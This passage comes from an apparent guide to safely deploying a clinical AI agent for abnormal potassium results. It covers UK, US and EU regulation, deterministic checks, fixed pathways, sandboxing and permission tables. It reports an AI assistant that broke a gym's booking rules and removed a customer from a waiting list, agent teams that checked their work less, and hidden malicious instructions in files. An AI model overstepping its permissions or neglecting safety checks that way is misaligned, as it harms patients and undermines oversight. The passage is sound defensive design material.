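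The laboratory's phone call may prevent fewer missed dangerous results than the network expects. Suppose it covers four of the week's five dangerous results. The fifth is a potassium of 5.7 in a man whose kidneys are failing quickly, and only somebody who reads his record will see the danger. The agent was already unlikely to miss the results that the laboratory phones about, such as a potassium of 6.9. If it misses 2% of dangerous results, about five a year, most of the misses will probably be among the 52 results a year that resemble this man's. The laboratory doesn't phone about those, so the network shouldn't lower the likelihood score until it has tested the agent on such cases.

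### England's clinical safety standards

In England, hazard logs are a legal requirement. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* explains that developers of health software must assess its risks under the standard DCB0129, and organisations that use the software must do so under DCB0160. Whether the product is also a medical device depends separately on the UK's device regulations.

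NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* lists DCB0129 version 4.2 and DCB0160 version 3.2, both from 2018, as current. A developer must appoint a clinical safety officer. In *Clinical Safety*, NHS England asks suppliers for a risk management plan, a safety case report and a version-controlled or timestamped hazard log that tracks each hazard from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring.

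The clinic's own assessment matters because the vendor can't know everything about the clinic. A vendor can test how its agent handles an outdated medicine list, for example, but only the clinic can find out how many of its lists are outdated.

NHS England's template for the log has columns for "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls", and Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129/0160 standards part 6* (2025) reports that people interpret them in many different ways. In the potassium example, a nurse might already read every abnormal result at the end of the day. If the network counts this check as an existing control, the initial risk of a missed result looks low. But if the network then gives her other work because the agent is in use, that score is too low. The log should list the controls on which each score is based.

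The standards may soon change. NHS England's consultation on them closed on 11 September 2026. According to HTN, a health technology news site, NHS England asked whether other risk management standards should replace them. One reason for the review is that developers now release software in short cycles. Short cycles also affect agents whose language model changes every few months, because each new model can change the likelihoods in the hazard log.

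### The American exemption for decision support

In the United States, the maker of a medical device often needs the FDA's clearance or approval before selling it. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software is not a device at all. It has to meet all four of these criteria:

| Criterion | What the law requires | The potassium agent (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data | The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or a signal | Meets it: the agent reads a finished result |
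| 2. Information | It displays, analyses or prints medical information | Meets it |
| 3. Recommendation | It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional | Depends on the function |
| 4. Independent review | It lets the professional check the basis of a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software | Depends on urgency and on what the draft shows |

The FDA explained how it reads these criteria in guidance issued on 6 January 2026 and reissued with a small correction on 29 January. The guidance isn't binding, but a maker who ignores it takes a risk. The FDA applies the criteria to each function separately, so one product can have some functions that are devices and others that aren't.

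The FDA uses potassium as an example. Software that calculates a potassium level from the electrical response of a laboratory test fails the data criterion, but a potassium level already in the electronic health record is ordinary medical information.

The rule is less clear for repeated measurements. The FDA calls a series of readings a "pattern", which fails the data criterion, and its examples include repeated blood tests for heart damage over 24 hours. It also accepts that there is a continuum between a single reading and a continuous stream. Comparing the 71-year-old woman's potassium of 6.3 with her 4.6 three months earlier would probably meet the criterion, but tracking an intensive care patient's potassium every two hours might not.

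### When the software recommends one thing

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software met the recommendation criterion only if it offered the clinician a list of options. Lawyers complained that this made no sense when only one option was right. Since January 2026, the FDA has not enforced device requirements on a function that gives a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets the other criteria. For example, software may recommend one antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms and history.

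At a public meeting in March recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials explained that such software still fails the recommendation criterion and that the agency is choosing not to enforce the rules. The FDA could end that policy by revising the guidance, without a new law from Congress. The law firm Cooley takes a broader view in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), writing that such software can now count as non-device software. Covington, another law firm, points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA never defines "clinically appropriate".

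Suppose a patient on spironolactone has a potassium of 5.7 and is otherwise well. A doctor might halve the dose, stop the drug or repeat the test first. A draft that offers only "stop spironolactone" would fall outside the new policy, because several options are reasonable. The agent should list these options and may rank them, since the FDA accepts prioritised lists.

If a patient's potassium is 6.3, the clinic's protocol might leave only one option, withholding the drug until the repeat result arrives. The single-recommendation policy seems to fit this case, but the urgency can disqualify the function from exemption under the independent review criterion. Medical situations with only one right answer are often urgent, so the new policy may help makers of such agents less than it first appears.

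### How urgent is "time-critical"?

In the FDA's view, software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" fails the independent review criterion, because the clinician probably won't have time to check the basis of the recommendation. It also says that urgency makes automation bias worse. Cooley objects that the FDA's only cited source for this is a 2004 paper from an aeronautics institute.

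Law firms disagreed about whether the January guidance had changed how the FDA treated time-critical software. In 2022 the FDA had dealt with urgency under the recommendation criterion, though some critics said that the law contained no such limit. Covington concluded that the FDA had moved the limit to the independent review criterion without changing its approach. Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) emphasised that the agency no longer automatically excluded time-critical software under the recommendation criterion. Cooley thought that the FDA now considered urgency under both criteria.

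The FDA caused some of this confusion. Its 6 January version still mentioned time-critical decisions under the recommendation criterion, and the FDA deleted those words on 29 January, after Cooley and Arnold & Porter had published. In March, FDA officials confirmed that urgency now matters only under the independent review criterion. But several examples in the corrected guidance still describe urgent software as failing "Criterion 3 or 4", without separating the reasons. Covington's reading is the best supported, because urgent software still counts as a device.

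The FDA's public statements don't establish exactly when a decision becomes time-critical. Under the FDA's guidance, software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours is a device, but officials said in March that a recommendation about harm within 24 hours doesn't always fail the criterion.

The FDA's examples closest to the potassium case include both exempt software and devices. The FDA exempts software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug. It also exempts software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several options for intravenous fluids, provided the doctor can check the basis for them. But software that detects likely digoxin poisoning and recommends the antidote is a device, as is a sepsis alarm.

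The network should assume that drafting for the five dangerous results a week is a device function, although a vendor could argue for exemption because a doctor with a few hours to act on a potassium of 6.3 could well read and check a one-page draft. The network could remove potassiums of 6.0 or more from the agent's task, but then its doctors would get no help with the patients who most need it, and the agent would still handle the result of the man with a potassium of 5.7 and failing kidneys. In the example, the network keeps all 50 results with the agent, so it should ask the vendor for either FDA clearance of this function or the agency's written view, which a vendor can request.

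### Letting the doctor check the basis

For the less urgent results, the exemption depends on what the doctor can see. FDA officials said in March that a function built on a language model can meet the independent review criterion if it gives the clinician enough information to review the basis of its recommendations. In the potassium example, the draft should show the result of 6.3 and the earlier 4.6, the date the patient started spironolactone, the kidney function, and the protocol passage with its version date. It should also state that the agent found no laboratory comment about burst cells.

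The FDA also recommends that makers describe the data behind their software, so that clinicians can judge whether it suits their patients. In one of its examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram counts as a device partly because the maker gives too little detail about its training data. A vendor that uses another company's language model may not know what data it was trained on. The FDA allows other ways of meeting the criterion, and an agent that applies a published protocol to facts on the screen has a better case for meeting it than one that relies on what the model learned in training.

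### Advice that goes to patients

The exemption covers only recommendations to health care professionals. Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, although under other policies the FDA chooses not to regulate some low-risk products.

When the potassium agent drafts a message and the doctor edits and sends it, the doctor is the user and the advice is hers. If the agent itself messaged the patient to stop her spironolactone, she would get the advice directly from the software. Adding "talk to your doctor" at the end would not change much. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA proposed judging how strongly software directs people by the substance of its output, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The FDA also suggested that a function for patients may carry more risk because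 patients can't check the output.

Such products can still reach the market. In December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc's diabetes software, which talks with patients and gives them new instructions about their medicines. McGuireWoods, a law firm, reports that the software carries out a treatment plan specified by the patient's clinician. Innolitics, a consultancy for FDA submissions, describes it as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol.

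The network can now go through the agent's functions one by one:

| Function (invented example) | Likely status in the United States | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shows earlier results and medicines | Not a device | It only displays information |
| Drafts a repeat-test order for a mild result | Exempt | The doctor has time to check |
| Lists medicine options for a mild result | Exempt | She sees several options and the basis for them |
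| Drafts a patient message about a mild result for the doctor to approve | Exempt | The doctor is the user |
| Prepares any of these drafts for a dangerous result | Device | She may not have time to check |
| Sends treatment advice to the patient by itself | Device | The advice goes to a patient |
| Places a repeat-test order by itself | Unsettled | The agent acts and recommends nothing |

### Agents that act

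The exemption is for software that gives clinicians information or recommendations, and none of the examples in the guidance places an order. If the potassium agent orders the repeat test itself, it leaves no recommendation for the doctor to review, so the vendor would struggle to claim the exemption. Without the exemption, the function would be a device only if it served a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. Finding a free appointment looks like administration, but deciding that a patient needs another blood test looks more like diagnosis.

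Covington noted in January that the FDA had not addressed AI-generated prescription renewals either. Utah has waived some of its own rules to allow them, but a state can't waive federal device law.

The August discussion paper addresses the problem more directly. Under its proposal, the FDA would judge a function by what it does and how serious the consequences of an error could be. The activities range from giving neutral information, to giving information that directs someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting fully autonomously. Innolitics reports that, by this measure, autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. An agent that orders a repeat potassium test without a signature would rank high for activity but usually low for consequences.

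However, the paper doesn't settle whether such an agent is a device. It says only that some agents may be devices and others not, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), which calls the question a threshold issue. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA asked the public whether agents need extra evaluation because they take several steps, use outside tools and leave people fewer chances to review their work. The FDA's page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper proposes no policy change. Comments closed on 19 October.

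The FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Some lawyers doubt that the agency has authority over software that does a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. Until this is resolved, a clinic that buys an agent able to place orders should be able to switch off ordering without losing the rest of the product. The contract should also specify who pays if the FDA later decides that the ordering function needs clearance.

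### The European Union

European law has no equivalent of the American exemption. In the Snitem case of 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that software which uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device, even though it doesn't act on the body. American law exempts similar drug interaction alerts as long as a clinician can check their basis, so a vendor's product that is exempt in the United States may still be regulated as a device in the EU.

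The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation also classifies devices by risk. Under its Rule 11, as adopted, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least in class IIa, the second-lowest, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. If a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm, the software belongs in class III, the highest. Missing a potassium of 6.3 can be fatal, so a vendor would have trouble defending a low class for the potassium agent.

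The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds further duties for high-risk AI systems, which include AI medical devices that need this kind of independent assessment. Legislators considered moving medical devices out of the part of the Act where these duties apply directly, but the final compromise kept them there, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

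Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. Oversight must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The Act doesn't require a clinician to approve every action in advance, so it could allow a clinician to review an agent's order for a repeat blood test afterwards, provided somebody can actually step in.

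These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* notes that the regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. The start date for AI in medical devices moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The start date for high-risk systems that the Act lists separately, which include software for sorting emergency patients by urgency, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The delay doesn't affect the Medical Device Regulation, so a German clinic that wants to buy the potassium agent today should already ask the vendor for its certificate under that law.

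## How the system is built

The invented clinic network's intended-use statement excludes patients on dialysis. To enforce this, the network can add a few lines of ordinary software that look for dialysis in the record and stop the run if they find it. This is a deterministic check: it always gives the same answer for the same record, and the language model cannot change it. Much of designing a clinical agent is deciding which jobs to give the model and which to give to such checks.

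### From the blood result to the signed order

When a potassium result arrives, software first has to establish which patient it belongs to and on whose authority the agent is working. It then ties the run to one record number and rejects any later request that carries a different one. This prevents the wrong-patient error listed in the hazard log. In *RadOnc-Agent*, Jiang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested such a check on a radiotherapy agent at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona. In 360 test runs, they swapped in an identifier that didn't match the patient, treatment course or plan. The check blocked every mismatched request. Without it, 343 went through, because the agent noticed only 19 of the mismatches. The check can't catch the error if a nurse put the wrong name on the blood tube.

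The agent then needs facts about the patient. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), a set of test tasks for agents that work in health records, the agent sees only the answers to its own queries, not the whole record. Real record systems work the same way, so an agent that doesn't ask for the medicine list writes its draft without it. The network can prevent this by having ordinary software fetch the inputs that every case needs and give them to the model at the start.

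This probably reduces quality very little. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) compared three language models on the records of 100 patients. Some runs gave the model the relevant part of the chart, and others made it search with 13 tools and up to 40 actions. Working in several steps brought no general benefit when the model already had the relevant chart. Searching helped all three models with diagnosis, where the evidence was scattered across a long record. The potassium agent could therefore start with the standard inputs and search only for unusual facts, such as an old letter about a kidney transplant. The software must also distinguish an empty medicine list from one that failed to load, or the model may proceed as if the patient takes no medicines.

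Next, the model plans what to do and in what order. A plan should stop the agent from drafting advice before it has the patient's kidney function results, but only if other software enforces the plan.

To carry out a step, the model writes a structured proposal that names a tool and fills in its fields, such as "order test, potassium, today". Separate software decides whether to run it. *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (2026) describes a design for connecting agents to medical devices that keeps the user's request in ordinary language, the structured proposal and the executed operation separate. The design treats the model as untrusted and uses fixed software to determine which proposals are possible. If an agent has no tool for deleting a record entry, no mistake or malicious instruction can make it delete one through that software. The published gateway stops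 at the proposal, so its tests don't show how safely it would operate a real device.

Deterministic checks run between the proposal and its execution. They can confirm that every required field is present, that the units are right and that the patient isn't allergic to the drug. Jiang and colleagues ran 1,560 tests in which a required input was missing. The model requested the missing information or did not proceed in 1,516 of them (97.2%). It tried to proceed in the other 44, and the checks blocked every attempt. The checks don't assess whether a request makes medical sense, so a proposal to stop spironolactone can pass with the right patient, drug and dose and still be bad advice.

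Safeguards can also stop useful work. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (2026) tested MedGuard, a safeguard meant to make clinical agents more reliable when their tools fail. On one group of tasks, it cut unsafe outcomes for the model GPT-OSS from 62 to 0 out of 435, and the model completed more tasks. For Qwen3.5, unsafe outcomes fell from 12 to 0, but completed tasks fell from 481 to 297 out of 732. Even when no tool failed, Qwen3.5 completed 69 of 138 tasks with MedGuard, compared with 125 without it. On a different group of tasks, Ministral's overall success rose, but its unsafe outcomes also rose, from 172 to 307 of the 504 cases that required an action. A buyer should therefore ask for the numbers of unsafe outcomes and completed tasks, with and without the safeguard, for the model that the product uses.

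A clinician then reviews the draft and can catch advice that is well formed but wrong for the patient. The software should tie her approval to the exact text she saw. The approval should lapse if the agent changes the draft afterwards or a new potassium result arrives before she signs. The model must have no access to the signing function.

After she signs, ordinary software writes the order to the record. The gateway paper would require a verified identity, limited delegated authority and a check afterwards that the operation worked. The check matters because connections fail. If the record system accepts an order for a repeat test but its confirmation gets lost, a simple agent tries again and the patient gets two orders. The network can prevent this by giving each draft a unique number that the record system accepts only once. Reading the entry back also prevents the opposite error, where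 the agent reports an order that never reached the record.

The log stores every request, what each tool returned, which checks blocked a step, and what the clinician changed. It must also record the versions of the model, its instructions and the rules. Without these records, nobody could tell whether the agent missed a drug because the medicine list was out of date or because the model failed to use a current list. The log later supplies the data for monitoring.

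### Free planning or a fixed pathway

The largest choice in the design is how much freedom the model has between the result and the draft. Under free planning, it may use any of its tools in any order. In a fixed pathway, designers list the states that a case can be in and the permitted moves between them. Engineers call this a finite-state machine. For the potassium agent, it might look like this:

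| State (invented) | Condition for moving on | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Received | Record number and date of birth match, and no exclusion applies | Duty nurse takes the result |
| Gathering data | Kidney function, earlier potassium values, medicine list and protocol have all loaded | One retry, then the duty nurse |
| Drafting | The model returns a draft with every field filled | One retry, then the duty nurse |
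| Checking | The draft passes every deterministic check | Back to drafting once, then the duty nurse |
| Awaiting approval | A clinician signs | She handles the case herself; if nobody opens it in time, the on-call doctor does |
| Writing | Software finds the order in the record | Duty nurse and technical support |

The model still handles language tasks within a state, such as reading notes and wording the message to the patient. It cannot skip from "received" to "drafting", regardless of its confidence.

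This approach requires clinical work to be regular enough to write down, and *Empowering Locally Deployable Medical Agent via State Enhanced Logical Skills* (2026) argues that it is. Patients and computer systems differ, but the order of steps stays the same: a prescriber verifies the patient's identity, checks for allergies, looks up the drug in the hospital's list and submits the prescription.

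*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed plan for a fixed pathway, the Clinical Harness, and works it out for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. The plan divides the work into nine "skills", such as estimating bone density from a routine CT scan. Each skill has a card that, like a medicine label, lists the skill's purpose, patients, inputs, outputs, exclusions, evidence, safety checks and required human oversight. The treatment skill, for example, may suggest a class of drug, a follow-up interval or a referral, but it may not place orders, prescribe or adjust a dose. A clinician must review its suggestions before treatment starts.

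The harness around these skills determines whether an agent's proposed next step is allowed. It has four layers. The first runs safety checks on inputs, clinical limits and confidence. The second is a registry of skill cards, and a skill that isn't registered cannot run. The third moves the case along the permitted pathway and passes measurements between skills as structured data with units and sources. The fourth keeps a log that nobody can rewrite, and a skill can be suspended if the log shows repeated overrides or safety events.

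The harness stops a case if an input is unregistered or if the next step isn't in the pathway. It can block the bone-density skill when the scanner settings fall outside the range its developers tested, and the treatment skill when nobody has filled in the contraindications. If two skills disagree, the software sends the case to reconciliation or review instead of averaging their answers. Xu, Bao and colleagues chose this design because they think letting the agent choose skills freely makes its path unstable and makes it less clear who is accountable for that path.

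The Clinical Harness is a specification without code or supporting data, and nobody has shown that it works. Its designers say that the nine skills are not validated modules already in operation. They also accept that a harness can't make an unvalidated model safe, and that a technically correct check can fail if it produces too many alerts. For now, the paper is most useful as a checklist for writing a contract or reviewing a vendor's design.

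The designers of a fixed pathway won't foresee every case. Suppose 15 of the 50 abnormal potassium results a week don't fit the pathway, perhaps because the patient has just had a blood transfusion or the medicine list is in a scanned letter. All 15 go to the duty nurse. That is safe if she has time for them, but it saves the clinic less work than the vendor promised.

*FastOMOP* (Moeller-Grell, Shenzhang and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. The system answers research questions from hospital databases, such as how many patients take a certain drug. A planning agent decides which other agents to use and in what order, and the designers argue that a fixed program would destroy the flexibility they want. For safety, every database query must pass through a validation layer, which runs as a separate process and allows only listed operations. An agent that has made something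 up, or that an attacker has misled, can't change the validator's decision or switch it off.

The validator blocked all 20 hostile requests in a test, including one to delete patient records, but a validator that let through one hostile request in ten would still have about a 12% chance of blocking all 20. FastOMOP answered 84% to 94% of questions correctly, depending on the dataset, but only 40% of those that combined three or more medical concepts. The validator could not prevent the wrong answers, since a harmless query can still count the wrong patients. Moeller-Grell and colleagues conclude that the reliability problem lies in the architecture and not in the model's ability. Their results support that conclusion for blocking forbidden operations, but much less for producing correct answers. FastOMOP also only reads research data, so the results are limited evidence about agents that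 place orders.

RadOnc-Agent falls between the two designs. A language model chooses among 26 registered functions, and deterministic checks inspect each call. Jiang and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to measure what each contributed. The language model picked the right function in 98.8% of 7,800 runs, compared with 95.5% for a simpler program that picked the function whose description was closest to the request. The language model's advantage was largest for requests that were easy to confuse. Removing the system's memory had a larger effect than replacing the language model. The system completed 96.5% of 600 invented workflows when it kept the patient's details and earlier results from step to step, and 84.0% when it discarded them after each turn.

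The agent failed more often on longer workflows. It completed between 96.7% and 98.7% of the workflows that joined two neighbouring stages of care, but 92.7% of those that ran from the treatment decision to follow-up. A workflow counted as completed if every required function returned a usable output, even if that output was medically wrong. Of the 21 failures across all workflows, nine happened because an earlier result didn't reach a later step, and six because the agent did things in the wrong order or skipped a prerequisite. A fixed pathway should prevent those six failures and probably some of the nine caused by missing results. The agent ran on GPT-5.2, and a newer model might do better.

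For the potassium agent, a mixture is probably best. The model can search fairly freely within the one patient's chart, because searching doesn't change the record. Anything that leads towards an order should follow the fixed pathway, because the protocol is short, the inputs are known in advance, and a case that doesn't fit takes a few minutes of a nurse's time.

### An agent platform inside a Japanese hospital

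Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan has run its own agent platform, LLENS, since 14 September 2026. Like many Japanese hospitals, it keeps patient data on a closed network, so it can't use a model in a company's data centre. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes how the whole system fits on one server with eight graphics processors. The system uses Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

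LLENS gives the model wide freedom within a restricted environment. The model chooses which documents to read and which tools to use, and it can write and run its own programs in a sandbox, a sealed environment that can reach the network only through a few prepared connections. It can read the hospital's manuals but not change them. The server controls which tools each group of staff gets, and the conversation record includes every tool call. If an attached file contains a hidden malicious instruction, the model might follow it, but the damage should stay within that user's own conversation and files, plus any shared folders the user may write to.

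The results support letting the model search for itself, at least for documents. Enda and colleagues asked 180 questions about hospital manuals, fee rules and clinical guidelines. The model answered 97.2% correctly when it searched for itself, and 81.3% when software gave it ten passages from a single search. Nearly all the difference came from questions that required filtering or counting, where the model scored 87.8% with its own searches and 16.7% with the ten passages. The development team wrote the questions and didn't tune the simpler search, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

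Another test shows the drawback of letting the model decide which steps to take. The researchers asked it four times to analyse data on patients' falls and draw a chart. It was supposed to inspect the chart and then give it to the user, but it inspected the chart in three runs and handed it over in two. A fixed pathway would have required both steps every time.

LLENS isn't connected to the electronic health record yet. Staff export a file and attach it, so they have to make sure it belongs to the right patient. Nothing the agent produces goes back into the record automatically. The published tests used no patient data and didn't measure effects on clinical work. The platform shows that a hospital can host a capable agent without sending data outside, but the steps that pose the greatest risk to patients are still to come.

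### One agent or several

A designer can also split the work among several agents. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to do this in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*. One is to divide agents by medical specialty, so that a kidney agent and a heart agent might discuss a case. The other is to give each agent a task in a standard sequence, such as retrieving, drafting or checking. They consider the second easier to debug and to keep within rules, because each case follows a predictable path.

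Splitting a large batch of tasks among several agents can improve accuracy. *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* compared one agent that handled the whole batch with a coordinator that gave each task to its own worker agent. With five tasks, the single agent was 73.1% accurate and the team 90.6%. With 80 tasks, accuracy fell to 16.6% for the single agent and 65.3% for the team. This is a strong reason not to give one agent 80 tasks at once. The potassium network can avoid the problem without a team by starting a fresh run for each result.

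Teams of agents do worse than a single agent at work in which each step depends on the last. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), every team design lowered performance on such planning tasks, by 39% to 70%. Agents that worked independently, with no check on their output, amplified errors 17-fold. Designs with a checkpoint could catch some mistakes before they spread. Following up a potassium result is mostly sequential, so these findings are a reason not to use a team for it.

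An agent may also check less carefully when it works with other agents. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), Claude models built a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety target of catching 95% of cases and a cost limit that made the target impossible to reach, so the agents had to choose between them. Sometimes one agent did the job, and sometimes a manager divided it among eight coders running on the same model.

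The teams' programs missed more sepsis patients than the single agents' programs did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points with two Opus models and five points or less with two others. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. A good result for one agent therefore doesn't predict how a team of the same agents will behave.

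In the conversation records, teams tested the finished sepsis program less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task, but for little of the gap on the news task. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the job and left the whole to others. Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with making one agent the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it.

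The agents in this study were all Claude models writing software, but the same problem could easily occur in a clinic. For example, a retrieval agent might notice that the medicine list is two years old but still pass it on because checking is another agent's job. The network should start with one agent and deterministic checks. If a vendor offers a team of agents, the network should ask which one is responsible for the finished draft, and test the team as a whole.

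### How faults add up over eight steps

Suppose the potassium agent takes eight steps for each result. It matches the patient, reads four items (the earlier potassium values, the kidney function, the medicine list and any laboratory comment), finds the protocol, chooses the follow-up and writes the draft. If each step is right 99% of the time, all eight are right in 0.99⁸, or 92.3%, of cases. The other 7.7% contain at least one fault, so 50 drafts a week would include about four faulty ones, or 200 a year. Many of the faults will be harmless, such as a wrong date in a sentence that nobody relies on.

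The benefit of a check depends on how many of the steps it covers:

| Arrangement (invented) | Drafts without a fault | Faulty drafts a week |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 92.3% | 3.9 |
| Removes half the faults at one step | 92.7% | 3.6 |
| Removes every fault at one step | 93.2% | 3.4 |
| Removes half the faults at all eight steps | 96.1% | 2.0 |

Even a perfect check on the medicine list leaves more than three faulty drafts a week. A mediocre check at every step leaves far fewer, and a single check on the finished draft does too if it catches half of the faulty ones. A perfect check on one step may still be worth having when a fault there could kill someone.

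The calculation assumes that a fault at one step doesn't change the chance of a fault at another. Jiang and colleagues' results allow a rough check. Their agent chose the right function 98.8% of the time in a test of single requests, and its longest workflows needed 6.8 function calls on average. If failures were independent, the agent would complete 92.1% of those workflows, close to the measured 92.7%. For the shorter workflows, the estimate of 94.4% was too low, as the agent completed 97.8%. The close match for the longest workflows may be partly luck, because the test of single requests included deliberately confusing ones.

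In a clinic, errors are not independent, mainly because some patients' cases are harder than others. Suppose each step is right 99.5% of the time for the 45 less urgent results and 94.5% of the time for the five dangerous ones, whose records are longer and more complicated. The average is still 99%, and the weekly number of faulty drafts falls only slightly, from 3.9 to 3.6. But about half of the faulty drafts are now for the five patients with dangerous results. More than a third of those patients' drafts would contain a fault, compared with one in 13 under the simple calculation.

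Checks can fail together when they rely on the same information. A second language model that reads the same outdated medicine list as the first will probably approve the first one's draft, so it may remove far fewer than half the faults. Comparing the list with pharmacy records adds new information and can reveal a missing drug that both models overlooked.

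## Limits on what the agent may do

Even with a check at every step, the hypothetical potassium agent would produce about two faulty drafts a week, so the network has to decide which actions the agent may complete by itself. The network should record these decisions in a permissions table with one row for each action.

*Why Hospitals Need Authority Maps for AI Agents* (Tsipursky, 2026) proposes a similar document for every agent in a hospital. The document lists the person accountable for the agent, the systems and data the agent may use, the actions it may take alone, and the actions that need approval. Hospitals already control who may open which records, but permission to open a record doesn't settle whether an agent may change an appointment or message the patient.

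### Sorting the actions

For each action, the network should ask how badly a mistake could hurt a patient, whether anyone could undo it, and how soon somebody would notice. The timing matters because nobody can undo a mistake they haven't noticed. The network then gives the action one of five levels:

- Read: the agent fetches information and changes nothing.
- Draft: the agent prepares text, which a clinician edits and sends as her own.
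- Propose: the agent prepares a specific action, which takes effect only if a clinician approves it.
- Act with later review: the agent completes the action, and a clinician checks all or a sample of such actions afterwards.
- Forbidden: the software gives the agent no way to do it.

A doctor reviews both drafts and proposals before they are used. She has to work on the wording of a draft but can approve a proposal with one click, so the software should show her the reasons for the proposal and the other options beside the button.

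The agent should act first and be reviewed later only if a mistake would do little harm, staff would notice it in time, and they could reverse it. Otherwise, a clinician should approve the action before the agent takes it. The network should forbid actions that the task never requires, and actions where a mistake could do serious harm without anyone noticing.

| Action (invented example) | Worst likely harm | Can staff undo it? | When would they notice? | Level |
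|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open this patient's results, medicines and notes | Loss of privacy | No | At the next check of the access log | Read |
| Write a message to the patient | Wrong advice | Yes, until the doctor sends it | When she reads it | Draft |
| Book a repeat test for a mild result | A wasted visit | Yes | The same day, when a nurse checks the bookings | Act with later review |
| Book a repeat test for a dangerous result | Death, if the test comes too late | No | Perhaps too late | Propose |
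| Change a dose or stop a medicine | Hospital admission or death | Only partly | Days or weeks later | Propose |
| Close a result as needing no follow-up | Death | Only if someone reopens it | Possibly never | Forbidden |
| Move or cancel another patient's appointment | Delayed care for that patient | Not if the slot has gone | When that patient arrives | Forbidden |
| Change its own permissions or edit its log | Any of the above, hidden | No | Possibly never | Forbidden |

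A wrong dose change can be harder to notice and reverse than an unnecessary test, even though both can look like routine responses to a mildly raised potassium. If the agent books a test that nobody needs, the nurse sees it that afternoon and cancels it. If the agent wrongly halves a patient's spironolactone, nothing looks wrong the next day, but fluid may build up over several weeks until she becomes breathless and is admitted to hospital. Her doctor can then restore the dose, but only after the harm has occurred.

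The level for bookings depends on the nurse's daily check. If she checked only one booking in five, she would miss a single mistake 80% of the time but have an 89% chance of seeing at least one of ten similar mistakes (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Checking a sample is therefore a good way to find repeated faults, but it is acceptable only if each mistake does little harm.

Madrid-García, Benavent and Merino-Barbancho (2025), in *From chat to act*, also vary the amount of human control with the task and its risk. In their example, an agent responds to a suspected case of giant-cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness. It retrieves a blood marker of inflammation, checks the record for reasons to avoid steroids and reserves an ultrasound slot, all without human involvement. Allowing independence here is sensible, since an unneeded slot does far less harm than a late scan. But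 the example is hypothetical, and they knew of no published study of a fully autonomous agent in real rheumatology care.

Bookings can still harm other people. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't put them back. A clinic's waiting list matters much more, so the potassium agent may book only empty slots.

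The network shouldn't give the agent every permission in the table at the start. At first, a nurse should approve the mild bookings too, until the network has measured how often the agent gets them wrong. To end that approval, the network would have to amend its intended-use statement, under which a clinician approves every output. Some rows also need exceptions. Utah's trial of prescription renewals, for instance, excludes a list of medicines.

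### Why written instructions are not enough

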